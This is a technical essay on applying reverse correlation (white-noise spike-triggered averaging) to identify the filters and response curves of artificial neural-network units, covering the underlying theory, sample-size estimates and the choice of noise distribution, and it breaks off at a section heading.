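# Reverse correlation with random inputs for identifying the features of neural network units

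## What reverse correlation measures and why it might suit artificial units

Reverse correlation is a method for finding which features of its input a system responds to, using only a record of inputs and responses. An investigator feeds the system random inputs, weights each input by the size of the response it produced, and averages the results. Physiologists developed the method for nerve cells in the 1960s and 1970s. They also call it white-noise analysis or, for cells that fire discrete pulses (spikes), spike-triggered averaging. Artificial neural networks pose the same problem for every unit. Each unit turns an image, or some other list of numbers, into a single number, and training, rather than a designer, determines which inputs make that number large.

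### Inputs, filters and response curves

An input is a vector x of D numbers. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a vector of 784 brightness values, or a point in a 784-dimensional space. A unit is a scalar that the network computes, treated as a function f(x). The vector x can be the network's input or the activations of an earlier layer. Using activations is helpful for language models because text is made of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by adding small random numbers.

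We cannot tabulate f, because there are 2^6272 different 784-pixel images at 256 grey levels. In *Computation in a single neuron*, Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek (2002) similarly estimated that a nerve cell with about a thousand incoming connections has roughly 2^4000 possible inputs. To get around this, they assumed that the response depends on only a few numbers extracted from the input, and then tested the assumption.

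In the simplest case one number is enough. A filter is a vector w of the same length as x, and its dot product with the input, w·x, is the filter output. Geometrically w is a direction, and w·x measures how far the input lies along it; moving the input at right angles to w changes nothing. The one-filter linear-nonlinear model is then

f(x) = N(w·x),

where N, the response curve, is any function of one variable: a threshold, a saturating S-shape, a straight line. Only the direction of w has meaning. As Chichilnisky (2001), in *A simple white noise analysis of neuronal light responses*, points out, one can double w and halve the sensitivity of N without altering a single prediction.

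With K filters the model becomes f(x) = g(w₁·x, …, w_K·x), where g can be any function of the K filter outputs. The relevant subspace is the smallest linear subspace such that the response depends only on the input's projection onto it, and K is its dimension. The choice of individual filters is partly a matter of convention. Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek note in *What can a single neuron compute?* that a set of filters fixes both a subspace and a coordinate system on it, and that no coordinate system is preferred.

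### The procedure on a small unit

Take a unit with three inputs and the formula f(x) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). Its filter is (2, −1, 0), its response curve is zero up to a filter output of 1 and a straight line after that, and the third input has no effect. An investigator who does not know the formula tries four inputs:

| Input x | Filter output (hidden) | Response f(x) | Response × input |
|---|---|---|---|
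| (1.2, −0.3, 0.8) | 2.7 | 1.7 | (2.04, −0.51, 1.36) |
| (−0.5, 1.0, 0.4) | −2.0 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.6, −1.1) | 1.2 | 0.2 | (0.18, 0.12, −0.22) |
| (0.1, −1.5, −0.7) | 1.7 | 0.7 | (0.07, −1.05, −0.49) |

The last column averages to (0.57, −0.36, 0.16). Four inputs are far too few, and the 0.16 is entirely sampling error, but the average already shows the signs and rough proportions of the filter. If the inputs are Gaussian white noise, meaning that each component is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance (here one), the average settles at (0.65, −0.33, 0) as the number of inputs grows. This is the true filter multiplied by 0.33. The symmetry of the noise guarantees that this limit has the right direction for almost any response curve.

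The whole procedure has four steps.

1. Draw many inputs from Gaussian white noise and record f(x) for each.
2. Multiply each input by its response and average the products. The result estimates a = E[f(x)x], the activation-weighted average, which points along the filter.
3. Compute a·x for every input and sort the inputs into bins of nearly equal value.
4. Average the responses within each bin. A plot of these averages against a·x traces the response curve.

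For the small unit, step 4 gives the original curve on a rescaled axis. The curve stays at zero until a·x reaches 0.33 and then climbs with a slope of about 3.

For a spiking neuron, physiologists average the stimuli that preceded spikes to get the spike-triggered average. This is the same sum, divided by the number of spikes instead. In *Reverse correlation in neurophysiology*, Ringach and Shapley (2004) explain that the method is called "reverse" because one looks back from each response to the stimulus before it. Looking ahead from each stimulus to the response gives the same products, but looking back saves work when most moments contain no spike, because those moments add nothing to the sum.

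### From the ear to the retina

Reverse correlation began in the study of hearing. The inner ear filters sound before a nerve fibre turns the result into spikes. According to Rajan and Bialek (2012), in *Maximally informative "stimulus energies" in the analysis of neural responses*, Egbert de Boer and his co-workers in Amsterdam wanted to separate that filtering from the nonlinearities of spike generation. De Boer and Kuyper (1968), in *Triggered Correlation*, used an average-response computer, a laboratory machine that averaged stretches of signal aligned to a trigger pulse. The machine's output was proportional to the true correlation function if the signals were Gaussian and a pulse marked every threshold crossing, upward or downward. Using only upward crossings introduced a systematic error.

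In 1972 Panos Marmarelis and Ken Naka published a white-noise analysis of a chain of neurons, building on Norbert Wiener's theory of nonlinear systems. Marmarelis (1972), in a thesis on the catfish retina, found Wiener's own formulation impractical for a physical system and replaced it with one based on cross-correlation. Wiener's theory describes the response as a polynomial in the input. Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues (2006), in *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, explain that a response curve with a threshold or a ceiling needs many polynomial terms, and that the data required grow rapidly with the number of terms. The linear-nonlinear model instead restricts the number of input directions and lets the response curve take almost any shape.

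Chichilnisky's paper turned this into a self-contained guide for cells of the retina. The stimulus is a flickering coloured checkerboard, and x holds everything on the screen over the recent past. Even a modest display of 256 pixels in three colours over 15 time steps makes x a vector of 11,520 numbers. To test the model, Chichilnisky fitted it to a macaque cell and predicted the cell's spike counts for a new noise sequence. The typical error was 0.384 spikes per time bin. Predicting the counts without a model, by averaging the responses to nine earlier presentations of the same sequence, gave an error of 0.382. The model did less well on a second cell, with an error of 0.499 compared with 0.465 from averaging many repeats. Chichilnisky expected the model to hold best early in the visual pathway and to fail more often further in, where additional transformations come between stimulus and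 response. It may also fail for units deep in an artificial network for the same reason.

The technique is still in use. *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) relies on the spike-triggered average for a motion-sensitive neuron of the fly, and Dehghani's textbook treatment of neural computation, *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), includes spike-triggered analysis.

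### A theorem about nonlinear cells

If a single projection of the input determines a nerve cell's chance of spiking, the average finds that projection, however nonlinear the cell's response to it is. Rajan and Bialek call this "a theorem, not a heuristic data analysis method". Many users instead describe the average as a linear approximation to the cell, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that "the original idea was almost the opposite". Nerve cells are obviously nonlinear, and a linear description of them is seldom any good. When the theorem's conditions fail, the average need not correspond to any particular property of the cell, and the calculation does not reveal this failure because it contains no test for a second relevant direction.

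The looser reading has also been applied to artificial networks. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (Borji and Lin, 2019) applies the method to image classifiers and to single units inside them, and presents it as a first-order approximation of what a network does. This is correct for any unit, because under white noise of unit variance E[f(x)x] equals the coefficients of a least-squares linear regression and so gives the best linear fit. The stronger reading, in which the average and one curve account for the entire response, holds only for a unit with one filter, and a picture of the average does not show whether the unit has only one.

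### What changes in an artificial unit

An artificial unit's activation is a real number that can be negative, unlike a neuron's spike count, so its mean can be zero. The spike-triggered average divides by the mean response, which fails when that mean is zero, so the activation-weighted average omits the division. A constant offset in the activations doesn't change the result, because adding c to every activation adds c·E[x] to the average, and E[x] is zero. Reverse correlation also works for graded responses in physiology. Some retinal cells produce slow voltage changes instead of spikes, and Ringach and Shapley observe that forward and reverse correlation are the same calculation for these cells.

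The absence of spiking noise is more important. A neuron gives different spike counts when the same stimulus is repeated, while a unit in an ordinary trained network gives exactly the same activation each time. If such a unit has a single filter w, a plot of f(x) against w·x is a curve without scatter. If the filter is accurate, any scatter must come from other directions in the input, which is much harder to establish in a neuron because of spiking noise. A unit in a feed-forward network also keeps no trace of earlier inputs, whereas a neuron does. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall (2003), in *What causes a neuron to spike?*, found that the influence of one spike on the next is enough to make the standard analysis fail even in a very simple model neuron. Recurrent networks have the same difficulty because their units also keep a trace of earlier inputs.

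Artificial networks can process many stimuli quickly. Borji and Lin ran a million small noise images through a large classifier in about two minutes on a single graphics processor. At the 15-millisecond time bins of Chichilnisky's recordings, a million stimuli take more than four hours, and successive stimuli overlap because each contains most of the frames of the one before. The first advantage that Chris Olah, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, gives for his field in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* is that researchers can record every neuron's response to as many stimuli as they like.

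The case for random inputs looks weakest when an investigator has the network itself, and therefore its weights and gradients. The weight vector of a first-layer unit is its filter, so there is nothing to estimate. For a one-filter unit at any depth, the gradient of f at x is N′(w·x)w, which lies along the filter wherever the response curve is not flat. A single gradient evaluation there gives the direction that sampling approaches only slowly.

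### Why use random inputs at all

Someone who can send inputs to a model and read its output score, but cannot see inside it, cannot compute its gradients. Borji and Lin stress that reverse correlation works on any black box that responds to a stimulus.

A second reason is that the weights of a deep unit describe how it combines the activations of the layer below, which may not show what feature of the input it responds to. Suppose the layer below contains h₁ = max(0, x₁) and h₂ = max(0, −x₁). A unit that computes h₁ − h₂ is linear in the input, because the difference equals x₁. If the sign of the second weight is flipped, the unit computes h₁ + h₂, which is the absolute value of x₁. A real network combines thousands of such terms over many layers, so measuring a unit's overall response to the input is often easier than working it out from the weights.

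Reverse correlation with random inputs also does not depend on a particular dataset. A common way to interpret a unit is to collect the images that excite it most, but those images can only come from the dataset. Physiologists had the same limitation when they tested neurons with spots and bars. Agüera y Arcas and Fairhall note that simple test stimuli require a strong assumption about what the neuron responds to, whereas white noise requires very little. The disadvantage of noise is that it looks nothing like the inputs the network was trained on, so a unit may hardly respond to it, or may respond for reasons that do not matter in ordinary use.

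So the method's usefulness for artificial networks depends on which units are close enough to the one-filter model for the average to identify their feature, and on what an investigator can recover from the others. The average can fail even for a unit with a single filter. The unit h₁ + h₂ depends only on x₁, but it responds equally to x₁ and −x₁, so the contributions cancel in pairs and the average is zero. With more than one filter, the failure can be less obvious because the average can be nonzero and still match none of the filters. A unit that computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) has two relevant directions, one for each input, but its average is (0.5, 0.5) in those coordinates, which is the diagonal between them. As Schwartz and colleagues explain, the average of a multi-filter response still lies within the span of the filters. It therefore gives one valid direction out of K, but does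 not show how many are missing.

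## Recovering one filter and its response curve

A unit with one filter computes f(x) = g(w·x), where w is the filter, with length 1, and g is the response curve. If x is Gaussian white noise with variance σ² in each of its D components, the activation-weighted average a = E[f(x)x] is a multiple of w. This follows from symmetry for any response curve, and Stein's lemma, an identity about normal distributions, gives the size of the multiple.

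### The symmetry argument

Chichilnisky's proof groups the inputs into pairs. Each input x has a mirror image on the other side of the line through w, namely x* = 2(w·x)w − x. If w is (1, 0), for example, the mirror image of (0.8, 0.5) is (0.8, −0.5). The two inputs have the same length, and the density of Gaussian white noise depends only on length, so both are equally likely. They also have the same filter output, so the unit gives both the same response. Together they add

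g(w·x)(x + x*) = 2g(w·x)(w·x)w

to the sum. This vector lies along w. Every other pair also adds a vector along w, so the whole average does too:

a = c·w, with c = E[g(z)z] and z = w·x.

The proof does not use the slope of g. *Convergence properties of three spike-triggered analysis techniques* (Paninski, 2003) gives the exact conditions for a spiking neuron. The average converges to the filter's direction if the stimulus distribution is the same in every direction and the filter's mean output over the stimuli that precede spikes is nonzero. The response curve need not be continuous. If the distribution lacks this symmetry, some response curve will make the average converge to the wrong direction.

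### The average as a mean gradient

For Gaussian white noise, Stein's lemma states that

E[f(x)x] = σ²E[∇f(x)].

The left side requires only inputs and activations, and the right side is the unit's gradient averaged over the noise, so reverse correlation estimates this average without computing any gradients.

*Integration by Parts on Rd and Stein's Identity* (Liu, 2026) derives the identity from the fact that shifting a function does not change its integral over the whole space. This holds for the product of f and the noise density p under a small shift in any direction, so ∫∇(pf)dx = 0. By the product rule, ∫p∇f dx + ∫f∇p dx = 0. For Gaussian noise, ∇p = −(x/σ²)p, so the second integral is −E[f(x)x]/σ² and therefore E[f(x)x] = σ²E[∇f(x)].

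The lemma holds for any number of filters. With one filter, ∇f(x) = g′(w·x)w, so

a = σ²E[g′(z)]w.

The constant c is thus σ² times the mean slope of the response curve. The ReLU activation function, max(0, y), has slope 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, so its mean slope is the probability that the unit is on. This explains the result for the three-input unit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1). Its gradient is (2, −1, 0) when it is on, and noise of unit variance turns it on 33% of the time, so the average gradient is (0.65, −0.33, 0). *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (Belrose and Rigg, 2025) uses the same identity to calculate such averages directly from a layer's weights.

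Liu's version of the proof covers ReLUs because it needs only weak derivatives, which a function with a kink still has. It does not cover a unit that jumps from 0 to 1 when z exceeds a threshold. That unit's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so averaging the gradients that a network's software returns would give zero. The symmetry argument still applies, however, so the activation-weighted average recovers the filter. With the threshold at zero and σ = 1, the average is 0.40w.

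### When the constant is zero

The constant c is zero if the rising and falling parts of g cancel when weighted by how often the noise reaches them. This always happens for an even response curve, such as |z| or z², because its slope at −z is the opposite of its slope at z. In Dehghani's simulations with 120,000 noise samples, the average had a correlation of 0.990 with the true filter for a linear-nonlinear unit. The correlation was 0.061 for a unit driven by the square of the filter output, although the two units are equally selective.

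A response curve that only rises, or only falls, has a nonzero constant unless it is flat. First-layer units with a ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activation function have such curves. For units deeper in a network, the constant can be zero, and not only when the curve is even. For example, the curve z³ − 3z is odd, but its mean slope under noise of unit variance is 3E[z²] − 3 = 0.

An average near zero has several possible explanations. The unit may have an even response curve, the curve's rises and falls may happen to balance, the unit may ignore the input, or it may never have turned on during the experiment. If the recorded activations vary from input to input, they rule out the last two explanations, because the unit must be responding to something that the average misses.

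### The procedure for graded activations

Averaging and binning also work for activations that can be positive or negative, but it is better to subtract the mean activation from each activation before averaging. Dividing the resulting estimate â by its length gives the estimated filter ŵ, and ‖â‖/σ² estimates the size of the mean slope. The response curve should then come from fresh noise inputs, sorted into bins of nearly equal ŵ·x, and show the mean and spread of the activations in each bin.

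Subtracting the mean activation removes some of the sampling error without changing what the average converges to. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 plus a small response to the input. Without the subtraction, each noise input enters the sum with a weight of about 10, and it takes more samples for these large random terms to cancel.

The fresh inputs prevent a bias. Each input in the original sample helped to build ŵ, and those with large activations contributed most, so they line up with ŵ better than with the true filter. In some cases, Chichilnisky likewise recommends using separate stretches of recording to estimate the filter and the curve.

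Noise inputs cover only part of the response curve. The filter output is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so only 0.27% of inputs give an output more than 3σ from zero, and the outer bins are nearly empty. With an artificial unit, one can evaluate f directly at tŵ for any number t. If the unit has only one filter and ŵ is accurate, this gives the same curve as the binned averages. When ŵ is accurate, a difference between the two curves is therefore evidence that other directions affect the response.

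### Tanh and GELU units

Physiologists often compute the response curve as a ratio of two histograms. Pratt, Deora and colleagues (2017), in *Neural evidence supports a dual sensory-motor role for insect wings*, did this for strain-sensing neurons in hawkmoth wings. They collected the 40 milliseconds of wing movement before each spike and an equal number of 40-millisecond stretches from random times. They projected both sets onto the spike-triggered average, divided the histogram of pre-spike projections by the histogram of random ones, and multiplied the ratio by the mean firing rate. Schwartz and colleagues explain that this is an application of Bayes' rule, by which the chance of a spike given a filter output is proportional to that output's frequency before spikes divided by its overall frequency.

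The histogram ratio requires responses that are counts of events. A tanh unit with no bias is negative for half of all inputs, and its activations sum to about zero, so there is no histogram of "spike-eliciting" inputs and no mean rate to multiply by. The mean activation in each bin can be used instead, because it is defined for activations of either sign. For spikes, it equals the histogram ratio times the mean rate. If a bin holds nᵦ of the n stimuli and Sᵦ of the S spikes, that product is (Sᵦ/S)/(nᵦ/n) × S/n = Sᵦ/nᵦ, the mean number of spikes per stimulus in the bin.

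The average itself works well for tanh. Inputs on the negative side of the filter give negative activations, and multiplying the two gives a product on the positive side, so both halves of the noise contribute. With no bias and a filter output of unit variance, the constant is about 0.61, compared with 0.5 for a ReLU.

The average can be misleading for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its argument y by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y. The curve dips to −0.17 at y = −0.75 before it rises. For GELU(w·x − b) under noise of unit variance, the constant, which is the mean slope, is 0.5 when b = 0, as for a ReLU. When b = 2, most inputs fall where the curve slopes downward, so the mean slope is −0.025 and the average points in the opposite direction to the filter. Near b = 1.7 the slopes cancel and the average is zero, although the curve is neither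 even nor odd.

Someone who looks only at a picture of the average would conclude that this unit responds to the negative of its real feature. The mistake is visible in the response curve, where the large activations appear at strongly negative values of ŵ·x. Transforming the activations before averaging can also correct the sign. Any function of f(x) still depends on x only through w·x, so the theorem still applies. Setting the negative activations to zero leaves a curve that never falls, and the new average has the correct sign. For b = 2, 784 input dimensions and 10,000 samples, this changes the cosine between the average and the filter from about −0.7 to about +0.7.

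### The test on retinal cells

Chichilnisky measured response curves for ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina. The curves typically rose more and more steeply, and with stronger stimuli they often flattened at the top. A scaled cumulative normal distribution function fitted them well with three parameters: a maximum firing rate, a sensitivity and a baseline drive.

Chichilnisky examined two macaque cells in detail, but tested the model's predictions against averages of repeated presentations in 25 cells from three macaque retinas. The model's errors were generally close to those of the averages, and twelve cells from a salamander retina gave a similar result. Chichilnisky selected the cells only for stable responses, not for how well the model fit them.

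This is good evidence for the model, but only under the narrow conditions of the test. In the detailed examples the whole screen flickered together, so the stimulus had no spatial pattern. A cell that combines light from different places nonlinearly could pass such a test. *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells* (2026) reports, from recordings in marmosets, that many cells do combine light this way. A model that also accounts for spatial contrast within the receptive field predicted their responses to artificial and naturalistic movies better than common models with linear spatial summation, though the size of the improvement depended on the cell type.

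An equivalent test on an artificial unit can be stricter because the unit has no spiking noise. The test needs no repeated presentations, and a perfect model would have zero error.

### How many samples the average needs

An average over a finite sample is the true average plus random error, and most of that error is at right angles to w. Along w the estimate is close to c. In each of the D − 1 perpendicular directions, the estimate is a mean of n terms, and each term is an activation times an independent normal number. With σ = 1, the variance of that mean is E[f²]/n. The perpendicular errors together have an expected squared length of (D − 1)E[f²]/n, which gives

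cosine between â and w ≈ c / √(c² + (D − 1)E[f²]/n).

Plan, Vershynin and Yudovina (2014) prove in *High-dimensional estimation with geometric constraints* that the expected squared error is exactly [Var(f(x)z) + (D − 1)E[f²]]/n. The variance term is the error along w. It doesn't grow with the dimension, so it is usually negligible for images. Subtracting the mean activation replaces E[f²] with the variance of f.

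For the unit max(0, w·x − b), a higher threshold b makes the estimate of w less accurate at a given sample size. The activation-weighted average of the inputs has expected length c = P(z > b), the probability that the unit is on. The mean squared activation is E[f²] = (1 + b²)P(z > b) − b·p(b), where p is the standard normal density. For b = 0, both quantities equal 0.5. With 784 input dimensions and 10,000 samples, the perpendicular error has a squared length of 783 × 0.5/10,000 = 0.039, so the cosine with w is 0.5/√(0.25 + 0.039) = 0.93. For b = 2, c falls to 0.023 and E[f²] to 0.0058, so the cosine is 0.0228/√(0.000518 + 0.000452) = 0.73.

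| Threshold b | Inputs that turn the unit on | Cosine, 10,000 samples | Same, mean subtracted | Cosine, 1,000,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 |

The squared cosine is roughly the share of the estimate's squared length that lies along the filter's direction. That share is 86% at a cosine of 0.93, just over half at 0.73, and a tenth at 0.32. A picture of the last estimate would look like noise, even though its cosine is far above the 0.04 or so typical of a random direction in 784 dimensions. Subtracting the mean activation improves the estimate for the unit with b = 0 but changes almost nothing for the other units, because their mean activation is already close to zero.

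A poor filter estimate also distorts the response curve. If the cosine between the estimated and true filters is 0.73, the true filter outputs of inputs with the same ŵ·x vary with a standard deviation of about 0.68. Binning averages over this variation. For the unit with b = 2, the mean activation in the bin at ŵ·x = 3 is about 0.38, whereas the unit's response at a true filter output of 3 is 1. The sharp threshold becomes a gentle bend, and the activations within each bin are scattered. This scatter comes entirely from sampling error in the filter estimate, but it can be mistaken for evidence of a second filter.

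Reusing the original 10,000 inputs for the curve distorts it in the other direction, making the unit appear more selective for ŵ than it is. For the same unit, an input's own contribution to the average raises its apparent filter output by roughly 2.5 times the unit's activation on that input. The unit's mean activation when it is on is 0.37, so the typical active input moves to the right by nearly one standard deviation.

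In practice w is unknown, so an investigator can't compute the cosine directly. Schwartz and colleagues estimate the error by bootstrapping. They randomly resample the data many times, recompute the filter each time, and measure the angles between these estimates and their mean. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes, so an investigator can use a pilot experiment to estimate how much more data a given accuracy requires. When samples are easy to generate, a simpler check is to split the inputs into two halves, compute an average from each, and take the cosine r between them. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the cosine between the full-sample average and w is about √(2r/(1 + r)).

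### Rarely active units

The number of inputs that turn a unit on is a better guide to accuracy than the total number of inputs. To reach a cosine of 0.95 in 784 dimensions without subtracting the mean, the ReLU unit needs about 14,000 samples if b = 0, 81,000 if b = 2 and 810,000 if b = 3. Of these, about 7,200, 1,800 and 1,100 turn the unit on. Each active input is more informative for a rarely active unit because it lies further along the filter, with a mean filter output of 0.8 for b = 0 and 3.3 for b = 3. In Paninski's result for spiking neurons, which has the same form, the error grows with √(D − 1) and falls with the square root of the spike count and with the mean filter output of the stimuli that precede spikes.

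Sampling can therefore continue until each unit of interest has been on a certain number of times. The same set of noise inputs can be used for all the units in a layer, and a million inputs are enough for thresholds up to about three standard deviations. At b = 4, that many inputs turn the unit on only about 32 times and give a cosine of 0.54, and reaching 0.95 would take about 22 million.

Prior knowledge about the filter can reduce these numbers. Plan and colleagues show that if w has only s nonzero components, one can keep the s largest entries of the average and set the rest to zero. The number of samples needed then grows in proportion to s·log(2D/s) instead of D. For a filter confined to 25 of 784 pixels, that expression is about 100. The reduction is similar for a 28-by-28 filter that is the product of a row profile and a column profile, because it has far fewer free parameters than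 pixels. If the assumed structure is wrong, imposing it deletes real parts of the filter.

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, point out that methods built on exact zero activations don't carry over directly to current language models. They also find that the potential for sparse activation in the feed-forward layers grows with model size. Units that are quiet most of the time may therefore be more common in larger models, though the same units may not be quiet under Gaussian noise. A quiet GELU unit has small negative activations on most inputs, and these can reverse the sign of the average. For such a unit, it makes sense to discard the negative activations before averaging and to count only the inputs with clearly positive activations towards the sample size.

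Stronger noise also helps, because the number of samples needed for a ReLU unit depends on its threshold in units of σ, the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ turns a threshold of four standard deviations into one of two, which reduces the number of samples needed for a cosine of 0.95 from 22 million to 81,000.

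## Choosing the random inputs

The inputs, as well as the unit, affect whether the average points along the unit's filter. Chichilnisky's mirror-image proof requires spherical symmetry, meaning that any two inputs of the same length are equally likely. Gaussian white noise is the only spherically symmetric distribution whose components are also independent, so a program can generate it one number at a time. An investigator may still prefer other inputs, such as noise with only two brightness levels, noise with the correlations of real images, or real images.

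### Noise with only two values

Physiologists often use binary noise, in which every pixel is either black or white. It is easy to generate, and Schwartz and colleagues note that its high contrast generally makes neurons fire more. But binary inputs all lie at the corners of a cube, so their distribution is not spherically symmetric.

Suppose a unit has the filter w = (2, 1) and outputs 1 when w·x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each component of the input is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

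| Input x | Filter output | Response |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | 0 |

The two inputs that activate the unit have an average of (1, 0), so the estimate of the second weight is 0. More samples do not help, because there are only four possible inputs. A unit with the filter (2, −1) would give the same four responses, so no method could tell the two units apart. Ai, Lapanowski and colleagues (2012) use an equivalent pair of filters in *One-bit compressed sensing with non-Gaussian measurements* to show that ±1 inputs can leave a filter undetermined even with unlimited data.

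The second weight disappears because x₂ never affects the response. The first component contributes 2 or −2 to the filter output, so adding or subtracting 1 cannot change the sign. In general, component i affects a step unit only when the other contributions sum to within wᵢ of the threshold. If many inputs contribute and none dominates, this sum is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The chance that it lies within wᵢ of the threshold is then nearly proportional to wᵢ, so the average is nearly proportional to w.

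Ai and colleagues prove an error bound with the same dependence. For a filter of length 1, the bound on the squared error includes a term that does not shrink with more data. This term is proportional to the largest weight for smooth response curves and to its square root for a step. A filter spread evenly over 784 pixels has weights of 0.036, whereas the largest weight in the two-input example is 0.89 after scaling to length 1. Binary noise is therefore riskier for a first-layer unit that reads a 3-by-3 patch of a greyscale image, because that unit has only nine weights.

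Other non-spherical distributions distort the average differently. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a neuron with one filter and an S-shaped response curve. When each stimulus had a single nonzero component, the average shifted towards one of the axes. When every component came from a uniform distribution, it shifted towards a corner of the cube.

The size of the error also depends on the response curve. Chichilnisky points out that the average is still correct for a linear or half-wave rectified response, which includes a ReLU with no offset. With ±1 inputs, for example, max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) gives an average of (1, 0.5), which has the right direction. This does not extend to ReLUs with an offset. The unit max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 1) responds only to (1, 1), so its average lies on the diagonal rather than along (2, 1).

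An artificial network accepts any real number as input, so there is rarely a reason to choose binary noise. Gaussian noise can still lose its spherical symmetry if the software clips it to the valid range of pixel values. If pixels range from 0 to 1 and the noise has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, clipping sets 32% of the values to either 0 or 1.

If the inputs have a known non-Gaussian density p, another weighting can remove the bias. Yang, Balasubramanian and Liu (2017), in *On Stein's Identity and Near-Optimal Estimation in High-dimensional Index Models*, multiply each response by the score function S(x) = −∇p(x)/p(x) instead of by x. They use a general form of Stein's lemma,

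E[f(x)S(x)] = E[∇f(x)],

which reduces to the familiar one for white noise of unit variance, where S(x) = x. The disadvantage is that scores can be extremely large. For the gamma distribution that Yang and colleagues use as an illustration, which has a mean of 1, an input of 1 has a score of 1 and an input of 0.2 has a score of −15. A few unusual inputs can then dominate the sum, so the method truncates large values and accepts a small bias in return for less variance. It cannot correct ±1 noise, which has no density to differentiate. *Kernel Single-Index Bandits* (2026) uses the same identity to find a filter before estimating the response curve, in problems where earlier results influence which data come next.

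### Correlated noise

White noise contains very little large-scale structure. If each pixel has standard deviation σ, the mean of a 16-by-16 block has a standard deviation of only σ/16, so broad light and dark regions are faint. Such regions are common in photographs because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. Giving Gaussian noise the same correlations may make units that respond to large shapes more active.

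If the inputs have covariance matrix C, the average is proportional to Cw instead of w. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have variance 1 and correlation 0.95, and that a unit depends only on the first, so w = (1, 0). The average points along (1, 0.95), because the second pixel is usually bright when the first is. Multiplying the average by C⁻¹ restores (1, 0). Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, explain that this correction works for any elliptic distribution, which is a spherical distribution stretched or compressed along some directions.

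The correction also amplifies sampling error. In the two-pixel example, the variance is 1.95 along (1, 1) and 0.05 along (1, −1). Before the correction, the error along each direction is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the inputs along it. The correction divides by the variance, which leaves an error roughly proportional to one over the standard deviation. The error in the corrected estimate is about six times larger along (1, −1) than along (1, 1), because the two pixels rarely differ by much and the experiment provides little evidence about how the unit responds to their difference.

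Samengo and Gollisch suggest discarding directions whose variance is below some fraction of the largest variance, such as 5%. This makes the estimate more stable but removes part of the filter. In the two-pixel example, it would discard (1, −1) and return (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly gives the pixels equal weight. In one of their simulations, a 1.5% cutoff left only 9 of 20 input dimensions. For images, the low-variance directions mostly carry fine detail, so raising the cutoff reduces noise but blurs the filter. Another method adds a constant to every variance before inverting the matrix, which shrinks the filter's components along the uncertain directions instead of deleting them.

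The investigator can also avoid much of the problem by adding some white noise to the correlated noise, which sets a minimum for the variance in every direction. The investigator knows the covariance matrix of this noise exactly, whereas a physiologist who uses natural images has to estimate it.

Very strong correlations also cause difficulty for methods that look for several filters. Aljadeff, Segev and colleagues (2013) studied one such method in *Spike Triggered Covariance in Strongly Correlated Gaussian Stimuli*. It searches for directions in which the variance of the stimuli before spikes differs from that of all stimuli. To check whether a difference is real, investigators repeat the calculation with random spike times. In noise with the covariance of natural images, one direction, roughly the overall brightness of the patch, has far more variance than any other. Chance fluctuations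 along it are so large that they hide real differences in other directions.

Correlations in the stimuli affected the analysis of recordings from 22 ganglion cells in the salamander retina. The standard analysis found no significant direction for a third of the cells. When Aljadeff and colleagues removed the dominant direction, overall brightness, from the stimuli before testing the others, the number of significant directions rose for 21 of the 22 cells, and in one example cell it rose from one to six. Equalising the variances beforehand did not help in their simulations, because small errors in the estimated variances left some of the correlations in place. Discarding low-variance directions helped only within a narrow range of cutoffs. However, after they removed the dominant direction, a simulated neuron needed fewer correlated stimuli than white-noise stimuli for the same result. Correlated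 noise can therefore be more efficient if the investigator tests overall brightness separately.

### How strong the noise should be

Stronger noise turns on units with high thresholds more often, but it can also change the average. For a unit with one filter, changing σ changes the average's length and sometimes its sign, but the average stays on the same line.

With several filters, the direction can change too. In the unit max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂ − 2), the first part has no threshold and the second has a threshold of 2. For Gaussian white noise, the average has the same direction as the mean gradient, whose components are the probabilities that each part is on.

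| Noise σ | First part on | Second part on | Angle of the average from the x₁ axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 2.6° |
| 2 | 50% | 15.9% | 17.6° |
| 4 | 50% | 30.9% | 31.7° |

As σ grows, the angle approaches 45°. Someone who used only σ = 1 would probably conclude that the unit responds to x₁ alone. The average depends on both the unit and the noise, so a report of it should include σ.

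Hong, Lundstrom and Fairhall (2008) describe this effect in neurons in *Intrinsic Gain Modulation and Adaptive Neural Coding*. Physiologists had found that a neuron's filters and response curve can change quickly when the variance of the stimulus changes, which looks like adaptation. Hong and colleagues point out that a neuron with fixed properties and several filters can produce these changes, because stronger stimuli reach different parts of its response function.

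They also derive a relation that holds only for a single filter. An artificial unit has an equivalent. Let F(t, σ²) be the unit's mean activation under white noise of variance σ² centred on tw, where w has length 1. If w is the only filter,

∂F/∂(σ²) = ½ ∂²F/∂t².

If a unit has a single filter w, the effect of stronger noise depends only on the curvature of F along w. In one of the two model neurons that Hong and colleagues simulated, the firing rate kept rising with the variance even though the plots of rate against mean input mostly curved downwards. With a single filter, downward curvature would make the rate fall, so this neuron must have had more than one. A simpler test is to compute the average at two noise levels. If the two averages lie along different lines and sampling error cannot explain the difference, the unit has more than one filter. If they lie along the same line, that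 is weaker evidence that it has only one, since two filters can contribute in the same proportion at both levels.

### Pixels, token embeddings or a hidden layer

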